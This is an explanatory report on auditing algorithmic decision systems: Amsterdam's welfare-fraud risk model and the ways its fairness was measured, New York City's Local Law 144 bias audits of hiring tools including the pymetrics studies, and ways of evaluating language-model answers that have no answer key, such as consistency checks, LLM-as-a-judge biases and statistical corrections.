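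An auditor has to calculate every measure, because an improvement in one doesn't imply that another got worse. Lighthouse Reports writes that reducing bias on the false positive rate will "invariably" increase it on the false discovery rate or on the share flagged, but the identity doesn't imply that. If Amsterdam had made its model worse for non-Dutch applicants, so that it caught only 27 per cent of those who were investigation-worthy and had a false discovery rate of 39.6 per cent, their false positive rate would have fallen to 25.9 per cent. Both the false positive rate and the false discovery rate would then have matched those for Dutch applicants, and the gap in flagging would have shrunk from 18 points to 8. However, there would have been a wide gap in detection.

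### Choosing a measure and reweighting the data

Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that needless investigations are a burden that each group should bear equally. The city considered the false discovery rate too focused on efficiency.

With this choice, the two groups can have equal rates of wrongful flags even though blameless non-Dutch applicants are more likely to be flagged than blameless Dutch ones, which the city may not have intended. Among non-Dutch applicants, 40 per cent were blameless, compared with 53 per cent of Dutch applicants. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7 per cent of each whole group, it would have flagged 34 per cent of blameless non-Dutch applicants and 26 per cent of blameless Dutch ones.

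When the city tried its original model on applications from 2021 and 2022, the model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city responded by reweighting the training data, so that some examples counted more than others during training.

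In the standard version of the method, each example's weight is the number of examples that would share its group and label if the two were unrelated, divided by the number that actually do. Suppose a dataset has 500 people with Western nationalities, 200 of them investigation-worthy, and 500 with non-Western nationalities, 300 of them investigation-worthy. If nationality and label were unrelated, each group would have 250 investigation-worthy people. Each investigation-worthy Western example therefore gets a weight of 250 ÷ 200 = 1.25, and each investigation-worthy non-Western example gets 250 ÷ 300 ≈ 0.83. For the remaining examples, the weights are reversed, with 0.83 for Western and 1.25 for non-Western. These weights give the two groups the same base rate during training.

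In Amsterdam's tests, this nearly eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants in the share wrongly flagged. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, as did the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined.

Reweighting can also cause hidden harm. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on 3,000 simulated datasets in which every label was correct. When a minority group had the higher base rate, reweighting made the model miss about 82 more cases per 10,000 members of that group. About three-quarters of the apparent gain in equality came from this deterioration, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The paper is about medicine, where a missed case means a patient goes untreated, whereas a welfare applicant might benefit from being missed.

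Reweighting could correct the model or distort it, depending on why the labels differ between groups. It would partly undo the caseworkers' mistake if they had been too quick to label non-Western applicants as worth investigating. If the labels were right, it would train the model to ignore a real difference.

### The pilot

In 2023, the city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications over a few months. Bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. The city had earlier found the same pattern in its caseworkers' decisions, though this may be a coincidence.

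The model also flagged more people than the city had planned. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low, because more than half of the training examples were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A false discovery rate measured on a set with a high share of investigation-worthy cases does not show what the rate would be for ordinary applications. By the identity, if 7 per cent of applicants are investigation-worthy and the model keeps the detection rate and false positive rate it had for Dutch applicants, about 89 per cent of its flags will be wrong, compared with 40 per cent in the published figures.

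Accounts differ on how well the model did in the pilot. Lighthouse Reports found that investigators were barely more likely to find applications worth investigating than under the old process. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that in the final evaluation the model seemed to work better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but that the evaluation could not determine whether the model discriminated. The reporters say that the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city had no caseworker decisions from the same months to compare it with, but Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. Without a clear baseline, it is hard to tell which account of the model's performance is right.

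Chance could also explain some of the reversal. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men and 98 of the 800 women, or about 22 per cent more women than men. If the model treated men and women identically, a gap at least that large would still occur about 15 per cent of the time. With twice as many people wrongly flagged in each group, that figure would fall below 4 per cent. The pilot therefore raised a serious worry about bias but may have been too small to confirm it.

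The city ended the project in November 2023. Its *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still includes the claim that it treats groups more equally than staff do on almost all sensitive characteristics. An auditor who relied on that entry would be relying on a claim that the city made before the pilot and could not support afterward.

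### Trusting the totals and the labels

The reporters had to take the city's totals on trust, as with any totals that the audited organisation compiles. They saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, which largely agreed with the city's unpublished internal reports. Checks such as multiplying the share flagged by the false discovery rate can catch a copying error, but someone inventing figures could easily make them consistent.

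When the city reran parts of its analysis, it could not recreate the original split of its data into training and test sets. Its new results for the reweighted model led to the same conclusions as its bias report, but the figures differed by more than rounding could explain. An outsider without the city's records has little hope of working out which figures are right.

The reporters could not calculate error rates for migrant women because the city returned separate tables for gender and for citizenship. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that the reweighted model might still discriminate against migrant women.

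The outcomes in Amsterdam were judgements, because labelling an application "investigation-worthy" means giving an opinion that someone should look further. The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. The pilot also had a mild form of the selective labels problem. According to the register, an enforcement officer examined every application that the model flagged, while ordinary benefits staff handled the rest and could refer any that worried them. The count of applicants the model missed is therefore less reliable, and the false positive rate, the detection rate and the base rate all depend on it.

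A modest amount of bias in the labels would change the verdict. The published figures imply that the original model flagged 530 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, and that 354 of those 530 were labelled investigation-worthy. Suppose caseworkers had been too suspicious, and one in ten of those 354 had given no cause for investigation. The false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would rise from 33 to 40 per cent, level with the Dutch rate, and their false positive rate would rise from 44 to 48 per cent. No measure in the table would then suggest bias against Dutch applicants. The reporters had no way to tell whether caseworkers had made that many mistakes.

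## Auditing hiring tools under New York City's bias-audit law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using certain hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has carried out a "bias audit", which compares how often a tool favours people of different sexes and races. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. An auditor can meet its requirements without any data on outcomes, whereas the reporters in Amsterdam had outcomes for each group, even if they couldn't be sure that caseworkers had judged them correctly.

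### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, classify or recommend candidates, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. An employer or recruitment agency that uses such a tool must make sure it has been audited within the past year and publish a summary of the results on its website. The vendor has no such duty, though it can commission an audit and share it with clients.

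The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, set out the arithmetic in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates two figures for each group:

selection rate = candidates in the group who move forward ÷ candidates in the group who applied

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

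The auditor calculates the selection rate for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for the 14 combinations of the two. If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses a "scoring rate", the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants.

Federal enforcement agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. This four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. Local Law 144 uses the same ratio but sets no minimum. DCWP's FAQ *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) confirms that employers don't have to take any specific action on the audit results. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 can therefore comply with the audit law and still violate anti-discrimination law.

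The auditor must normally use historical data, meaning records from the tool's use on real candidates. These records can come from several employers, even if they were hiring for different kinds of jobs. However, an employer can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use test data instead. DCWP lets auditors decide what counts as statistically significant, and its only requirement for test data is an explanation of where they came from.

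Auditors must not infer anyone's sex or race, for example from a name. They leave out people whose group is unknown and report how many there were. They may also leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

### Nothing in the calculation concerns job performance

To calculate these figures, an auditor needs to know each candidate's sex, race and result from the tool. The calculation doesn't include how well candidates did the job or would have done it.

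Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each would do it well. One tool selects those 100 people, and another selects the other 100. Both tools select half the men and half the women, so both have an impact ratio of 1.00 and their published audits would be identical. Tossing a coin for each applicant would also give a ratio close to 1.00.

DCWP's final rule illustrates the scoring calculation with a tool that rates applicants for "culture fit". In the example, 64.2 per cent of Hispanic applicants and 37.5 per cent of white applicants score above the median, which gives white applicants an impact ratio of 0.58. The ratio shows a large gap, but not whether the score is a valid measure of culture fit or whether culture fit helps anyone do the job. One commenter in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* had argued that auditors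 can't evaluate bias without considering whether the scores are valid, and that the results would be "oversimplified, inaccurate and misleading".

The scoring rate can also hide a gap in who is selected. If two groups have 100 applicants each and 50 in each group score above the median, the impact ratio for scoring is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 18 of them come from one group, the selection rates are 18 and 2 per cent, and the impact ratio for actual selections is 0.11.

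### How missing group data can change the result

Many applicants don't state their sex or race. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 500 applicants in group A and 85 of 250 in group B. The selection rates are 40 and 34 per cent, so the impact ratio is 0.85. The tool rejected another 50 applicants whose group is unknown. The auditor has to leave them out, but the true ratio depends on which groups they belonged to.

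| Group of the 50 unrecorded applicants | Selection rate, A | Selection rate, B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the rule requires | 40.0% | 34.0% | 0.85 |
| All in A | 36.4% | 34.0% | 0.94 |
| Two-thirds in A, one-third in B, like the other applicants | 37.5% | 31.9% | 0.85 |
| All in B | 40.0% | 28.3% | 0.71 |

The ratio falls below 0.8 if at least 28 of the 50 belong to B. The missing people don't distort the estimate if they are a typical mix of applicants, but an auditor who doesn't know their groups can't check whether they are.

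A worked example in DCWP's rule has the same weakness. It gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.84 and leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race. If 22 of those people were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, and the selection rate for white applicants stayed the same, the ratio would be below 0.8.

The rule doesn't require the auditor to publish how many of the unrecorded applicants the tool selected. A reader who knows only that there were 50 has to assume that the tool could have selected any number of them, from none to all. If all 50 were in group B, B's selection rate could be from 85 ÷ 300 to 135 ÷ 300, or 28 to 45 per cent. At the lower end, B's impact ratio is 0.71. At the upper end, B is the most selected group, with a ratio of 1.00, and A's ratio falls to 0.89.

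Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, applied this reasoning to real audits. They spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 116, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. As published, 53 per cent of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In 83 per cent, the auditor lacked the sex or race of some applicants, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest.

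Where an audit gave the number of applicants whose group was not recorded, Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each impact ratio could be if all of those applicants belonged to the group in question. Under this assumption, which they accept is unlikely to hold, 70 per cent of the ratios could fall below 0.8. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28 per cent. Both percentages presumably include ratios that were already below 0.8 as published, so they overstate how often missing data could reverse a result. The 28 per cent figure is more realistic, though Gerchick and colleagues doubt that people who withhold their details are typical.

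Chance can also push a ratio below 0.8 when a group is small. In DCWP's worked example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, and their impact ratio is 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rule doesn't require auditors to test whether a gap could be due to chance.

### Invented applicants and pooled jobs

About 16 per cent of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found used test data, and some of these audits had little connection with the tool. In at least one, the auditor used a random-number function to generate scores for imaginary applicants. With enough applicants, random scores give every group an impact ratio near 1.00, however the tool treats real people. In another, every group in the test data had exactly the same selection rate.

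Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, but readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that had posted the report. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62 per cent of the audits.

Pooling results across jobs matters because opposite gaps in different jobs can cancel out. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a warehouse job, and another 100 from each apply for a finance job. The tool selects 60 from group A and 40 from group B for the warehouse job, and 40 from A and 60 from B for the finance job. Overall, it selects half of each group, so the impact ratio is 1.00, even though the group selected less often in each job has a ratio of 0.67.

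Pooling can also create a gap that doesn't exist in any job. If one job accepts 60 per cent of applicants from both groups and another accepts 20 per cent from both, the group that applies mostly for the second job will have a much lower overall selection rate.

### An audit of source code at pymetrics

Two studies of the same vendor, pymetrics, show how much the choice of data can affect an audit. The company screens applicants using online games that are supposed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, it trains a model to recognise applicants who play like the client's best current employees, typically 50 to 100 people.

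*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh et al., 2021) describes an audit of pymetrics that a team from Northeastern University carried out in the summer of 2020, before the city passed its law. The company chose the auditors and funded the work through a grant to the university, paying it in full before seeing the findings. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though the paper says they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

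The auditors received the source code for building models, six completed models, and a seventh with the data used to train and test it. They examined the company's claim that it tested every model against the four-fifths rule and released only those that passed.

The code calculated the impact ratio correctly, and the models did not take sex or race as inputs. The auditors then acted as a dishonest client, feeding in manipulated employee data to try to get a biased model past the test. Every attempt failed because the software either flagged the model or found a version that complied.

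The auditors found that nothing in the software stopped staff from releasing an untested model. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable. They also found that some groups had more missing game data than others, and that the company filled these gaps with the median value. More accurate ways of filling them barely changed the impact ratios.

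Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed their audit, which checked the company's promise about selection rates. They had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule itself and not to test combinations of race and sex, a test that Local Law 144 now requires. Although they had the source code, they did not investigate whether the games measure human abilities or whether those abilities "map to job performance", which they said was beyond their expertise as computer scientists. The company showed them a confidential presentation on how well the games worked, and they urged it to publish the results.

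### Four million applications, one job at a time

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained pymetrics' records of 4,197,168 real applications, submitted by 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics could not veto the findings.

Overall, the tool recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The paper's aggregate ratio, averaged across positions, is 0.84. Both are above 0.8, in line with an earlier analysis by the company's researchers.

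Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, because US discrimination guidelines apply job by job. They counted a position as having an adverse impact only if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to attribute to chance. Testing hundreds of positions will produce some false alarms, so they also applied a correction meant to limit these to about 5 per cent of the positions flagged.

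The tool had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data on them, or 10.6 per cent. Without the correction, the count was 136. The 82 positions received about 26 per cent of all applications from Black applicants. If the tool had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the group with the highest selection rate, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. The tool had an adverse impact on Asian applicants in 47 of 883 positions.

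This doesn't mean the Northeastern auditors made a mistake. They checked a test that pymetrics ran on each model before using it, with a sample of past players balanced by race and sex. Applicants for a particular job may be quite different from that sample, and the auditors had warned that they could not tell whether it was representative. The company said it retested models on real applicants and replaced any that failed, but the audit did not cover this. The two studies also used different cut-offs, and some clients had customised models.

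In the later study, about 60 per cent of applicants did not report their race, so Bommasani and colleagues think they undercounted the affected positions. Only 16 per cent gave the United States as their country and more than half gave none, so many applications may fall outside the American law whose standard the researchers applied.

They also found that, of the people who applied for ten positions, the tool rejected 4 per cent from all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Comparing groups would not reveal this, because a model can reject the same individuals repeatedly without changing any group's selection rate.

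Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, so they could not tell whether the rejected applicants would have done the jobs well. Bana made the same point about employers in an interview for HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, saying nobody can validate a screening tool without seeing how the applicants it rejects would have performed.

### Compliance and enforcement

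The number of employers that obey Local Law 144 is hard to determine because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies. Under DCWP's rule, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score, an interview and a reference equal weight doesn't need an audit.

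In a 2024 study, Wright and colleagues found only 13 different audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give candidates, according to Gerchick and colleagues' summary. They called this result "null compliance". An outsider can't treat a missing report as a breach, since the employer may have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that its tool falls outside the law. Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found audits for only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies.

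The reports that Wright and colleagues found contained 386 impact ratios, 96 per cent of them above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that over half of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Both findings can be true because a full audit has 23 ratios. If each had a 4 per cent chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about 61 per cent of audits would contain at least one.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and that 75 per cent of test calls went to the wrong place. An IT company's article, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports from the same audit that DCWP had looked at 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors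 found at least 17. It also reports that DCWP had received only two complaints in two years.

The small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers are complying, because a rejected applicant may not know that software was involved, especially if the employer has decided that the law doesn't apply and has sent no notice. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

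### The case for a narrow test

A narrow test has practical advantages. Employers already have many of the records needed to calculate selection rates, two auditors with the same records should get the same answer, and an official can check the published figures with a calculator. Wilson and colleagues say they could keep their audit narrow because hiring law already provides measures that are fairly easy to apply. They also think the audit succeeded largely because pymetrics had documented practices that outsiders could evaluate objectively.

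A test of validity would be much harder to standardise. Each employer would have to define good performance, follow its new staff for months or years, and account for the people it turned away. A city that required this of every employer might get very few usable audits.

Critics reply that the current test is neither uniform nor enforced. In a 2023 submission included in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools Updated*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, complained that the law defines the impact ratio but not an adequate audit. Gerchick and colleagues later found that 54 per cent of audits included a ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition because the denominator is always the rate for the most selected group. Auditors had chosen different comparison groups. As of their 2025 paper, Gerchick and colleagues knew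 of no enforcement action under the law.

The researchers also worry that people read too much into audit results. One vendor claimed its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when the demographic group of the vast majority of applicants was unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

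The Comptroller's review partly supports both sides. State auditors found at least 17 problems where the city had found one, which suggests that officials can enforce a simple rule if they look properly. But it also means that even a rule that is simple to check can go unchecked for two years.

Several of the critics' proposals would keep the test simple. Bommasani and colleagues want separate figures for each position. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to report ranges that allow for missing data, publish selection rates for applicants whose group is unknown, and use the cut-offs that employers actually apply. Much of this is arithmetic on records that the auditor or employer already holds, so concern about enforcement is a poor reason to leave it out. That concern is a better reason not to require every employer to prove that its tool picks good employees. But if bias audits don't test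 this, employers and vendors have no basis for presenting them as evidence that a tool picks good employees.

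## Checking AI answers that have no answer key

An employer can eventually find out whether the people it hired do the job well, but many language model outputs will never have a recorded outcome to check them against. Suppose the welfare office also uses a language model to answer claimants' questions and summarise long case files for staff. Many summaries of a file would be acceptable, and two experienced caseworkers might disagree about whether a particular one leaves out something important.

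Software testers faced this difficulty, which they call the oracle problem, long before language models. An oracle is any means of knowing a program's correct output. A calculator is easy to test because the tester can work out 12 × 12 by hand. In 1982, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out that some programs have no oracle, or no practical one, often because people wrote them to find answers they didn't already have.

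A tester who doesn't know the correct outputs can still check whether a program's outputs are consistent, as Rhea and colleagues did when they submitted the same CV to a personality test in two file formats. The tester can also have a second program do the same job and compare the results. Auditors of language models use both methods, checking outputs for consistency and having a second model judge them.

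### Answers that contradict each other

The probabilities of an event and of its negation must sum to one, so an auditor can catch some bad forecasts before anyone knows what will happen. With the welfare office's model, the check would go like this:

1. Ask for the probability that more than 5,000 people will claim a new benefit in its first year. The model answers 0.7.
2. In a fresh conversation, so that the model can't refer to its earlier answer, ask for the probability that 5,000 people or fewer will claim it. The model answers 0.5.
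3. Add the two answers. The total is 1.2, which is 0.2 too high.

The auditor can tell that at least one answer is off by 0.1 or more, whatever the true probability is, but not which one.

If the second answer had been 0.3, the model would have passed, even if the true probability of more than 5,000 claims was 0.1. A program that answered 0.5 to every question would always pass.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests how consistently models choose the better of two answers to a question, a task closer to assessing summaries. The researchers collected 650 questions with six answers each. Thirteen models compared every pair of answers to each question twice, with the order reversed the second time. The researchers counted how often the verdict changed with the order, and how many verdicts would have to change for a model's preferences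 to form a ranking without loops, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

In a preliminary trial on 1,120 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite contradicted itself on 25.3 per cent of pairs, and Llama 3 8B, a small model, on 76.2 per cent. At least one of two contradictory verdicts must be wrong, so the researchers could establish that Llama 3 8B got at least 38 per cent of its verdicts wrong without knowing which answers were better. In the main experiment, even the best performers, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, where all six answers came from one model and were similar in quality.

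The same reasoning doesn't establish an upper limit on the errors. A judge that always prefers the longer answer would get a perfect score on both of the researchers' measures, as would one that calls every pair a tie. Detectors that look for lies in a model's internal calculations don't solve this problem, because they miss honest mistakes.

Some evidence links consistency with accuracy. Feng and colleagues compared their consistency measures with two existing tests that use known or human-labelled answers, and found rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.89 across models. This makes consistency a decent way to weed out bad judges. But developers had probably not trained those models to pass these checks, and a developer who did so could make a model more consistent without making it more accurate.

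Human evaluators also fail the checks. On the harder questions, they were inconsistent on about a third of pairs, so an auditor can't assume that a person's verdict is a reliable substitute for an oracle.

### One model judging another

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed using language models as judges because human ratings were costly and most of its test questions were open-ended, with no reference answers. The judge either compares two answers or scores a single answer. The paper warned that scores may shift when the judge model changes. An auditor who uses a new judge each year could therefore mistake a change of judge for a change in answer quality.

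A judge may also respond to features that have little to do with quality. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Each model's score was the share of pairs in which it preferred the formatted version minus the share in which it preferred the plain one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76 and GPT-4o scored 0.10. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs preferred the formatted version 57 per cent of the time on average, while four of the five models preferred it 73 to 97 per cent of the time.

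Judges also differ in their biases. Llama 3.3 tended to prefer longer answers, with a score of 0.44 on a similar scale, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones. Newer models may behave differently, so an auditor needs to test the specific judge in use.

Soumik found almost no preference for whichever answer came first. This seems to conflict with the results of Feng and colleagues, but a judge that changes its verdict at random when the order changes will also favour neither position on average. Soumik also used identical answers for this test, which a judge can fairly easily call a tie.

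Before relying on a judge, an auditor should ask how its developers tested it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports how closely a judge's verdicts matched the labels on 54 collections of code. Human experts had scored only 15 of them. A model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39, so most of the agreement was between two models. If both made the same mistake, it would still count as agreement.

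### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

An auditor who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can correct for them. Let the judge read 10,000 of the welfare model's answers and approve 80 per cent. It accepts 90 per cent of good answers and rejects 70 per cent of bad ones, which means that it accepts 30 per cent of bad ones. If *g* is the true share of good answers, then:

0.80 = 0.90 × *g* + 0.30 × (1 − *g*)

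Solving this gives *g* = 0.50 ÷ 0.60, or 83 per cent. In general:

true share of good answers = (share approved − share of bad answers accepted) ÷ (share of good answers accepted − share of bad answers accepted)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) includes among the existing ways to handle an unreliable judge. The table shows how much the result depends on the judge's ability to spot bad answers. In every row, the judge approves 80 per cent of all answers and 90 per cent of good ones.

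| Share of bad answers the judge rejects | True share of good answers |
|---|---|
| 90% | 88% |
| 70% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 20% | 0% |

An approval rate of 80 per cent could therefore come from a good model or a useless one. To tell which, the auditor needs some answers that experts have verified as good or bad without using the judge.

A small set of verified answers leaves a lot of uncertainty. If experts check 100 answers and find 80 good and 20 bad, and the judge rejects 14 of the 20, its rejection rate is 70 per cent. But with only 20 bad answers, a 95 per cent range for that rate runs from about 48 to 85 per cent. The corrected share of good answers could then be anywhere from 74 to 87 per cent, even if the other figures are exact. The 100 verified answers alone would give a range of 71 to 87 per cent, so adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts barely narrows it.

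### How many verified answers a judge can save

The gain in that example is small because of a general limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, using the judge can at most halve the number of verified answers an auditor needs. Adding more of the judge's verdicts doesn't raise this limit. The result covers every unbiased method of combining the verdicts with the verified answers, meaning any that gives the right figure on average, as long as the auditor chooses the answers to verify at random.

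One such method, prediction-powered inference, starts with the judge's approval rate on the large set and adds the experts' approval rate minus the judge's on the verified set. In the example, the judge approves 80 per cent of the large set. Of the 100 verified answers, the experts approve 80. The judge approves 72 of those and 6 of the other 20, or 78 in all. The estimate is therefore 80 + (80 − 78) = 82 per cent.

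Dorner and colleagues showed that a refined version of this method, which gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative, is the best possible. It makes each verified answer worth at most this many:

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. If 83 per cent of answers are good, and the judge accepts 90 per cent of the good ones and rejects 70 per cent of the bad ones, ρ² is about 0.31. With this judge's help, 100 verified answers are worth at most about 145 verified answers without it.

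A simple case shows where the limit of two comes from. A model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them bad, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. The judge is most useful if all its mistakes are rejections of good answers. It then rejects the 100 bad answers and 100 good ones, so ρ² is 0.44 and each verified answer is worth 1.8. If the judge and the model both made fewer mistakes, this figure would approach 2 without reaching it.

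The judge could also make its 100 mistakes by accepting every bad answer. It would then approve everything, so the auditor would learn nothing from its verdicts, but it would still agree with the experts 90 per cent of the time. A high agreement rate, which developers often cite in a judge's favour, is therefore weak evidence. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 90 per cent agreement can overstate or understate a model's score by 10 percentage points. If the judge overrates one model and underrates another, it can rank them in the wrong order even when their true scores are almost 20 points apart.

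A judge that is worse than the models it marks can rank better models below worse ones. If the judge's own answers serve as the key, a model loses a mark whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. A test on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, used GPT-4's answers to mark Claude Sonnet and hypothetical models made by correcting a few of Claude's errors. GPT-4 was right 84 per cent of the time, but its marks badly distorted the ranking.

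In experiments with real models on MMLU and with human preferences on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the best possible gain was usually below two and often far below. With yes-or-no verdicts, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When the judge instead gave a probability that each answer was right, the gain also slightly exceeded two for a model 5 per cent less accurate than the judge. These models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are used.

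The limit depends on how often the judge makes mistakes compared with the model. If the judge makes half as many, the limit rises from two to four. A judge can therefore save a lot of work when an answer is much easier to check than to produce. In the welfare office, a judge could easily check whether the dates in a summary match the file, but deciding whether the summary omits something important may be about as hard as writing the summary.

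### Accepting some bias, and choosing what to verify

Shen and colleagues (2026) don't require their estimate to be right on average, so the proof by Dorner and colleagues doesn't strictly apply to their method. They estimate the model's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, keeping the judge's estimated error rates within ranges calculated from the verified answers. If the judge rejected 14 of 20 bad answers, their usual setting would keep its estimated rejection rate for bad answers between about 57 and 79 per cent. This rules out implausible values and makes the estimate steadier, but it introduces an error if the true rate lies outside the range.

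On simulated and real evaluations, the basic method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9 per cent compared with similar methods. A version that treats answers separately according to the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30 per cent compared with the best alternative tested. The gains were largest when there were few verified answers. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of verified answers, as it is for a simple average, a 30 per cent reduction is equivalent to having about 43 per cent more of them. The method still needs some verified answers, because it calculates its ranges from them.

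Another way to save money is to choose carefully which answers the experts check. This can matter a lot in medicine, where an expert cancer doctor may charge up to $500 an hour, according to *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method estimates how closely a judge model's scores track those of human experts. Several other models first score all the answers. A program then draws 20 random subsets and picks the one where the judge's agreement with those models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. The experts score only that subset.

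This reduced the number of expert scores needed by 32.5 per cent compared with checking answers at random. The method works only if a subset of answers that is typical of how the judge agrees with other models is also typical of how it agrees with people, which an auditor can't confirm from the models' scores alone.

### When experts disagree about the answer

All of these corrections assume that experts can tell good answers from bad ones. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied a task on which experts often disagree: judging which of two AI safety research proposals is better. A language model wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

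Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion didn't help overall, since agreement between researchers who had not talked to each other was 49 per cent afterwards. But when a researcher reported strong confidence after a discussion, researchers who had not taken part in it agreed with that researcher 68 per cent of the time.

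Baig and colleagues built their test from these confident judgements, keeping only pairs that the researcher had scored at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other experts would agree with the recorded preference 77 per cent of the time.

Even a perfect judge of proposals might not score 100 per cent on this test. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability *a*. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so *a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.77, which makes *a* about 87 per cent. A model that always picked the better proposal would match the recorded preferences only about 87 per cent of the time. If the researchers shared a prejudice, their preferences could be less accurate than this even with the same rate of agreement.

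The recorded discussions help explain why the researchers disagreed. In 17 per cent of disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time might have resolved these disagreements. Another 23 per cent came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work, which later experiments might settle. But in 21 per cent, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. That is closer to the dispute over what makes a job applicant "suitable", and more evidence may not resolve it.

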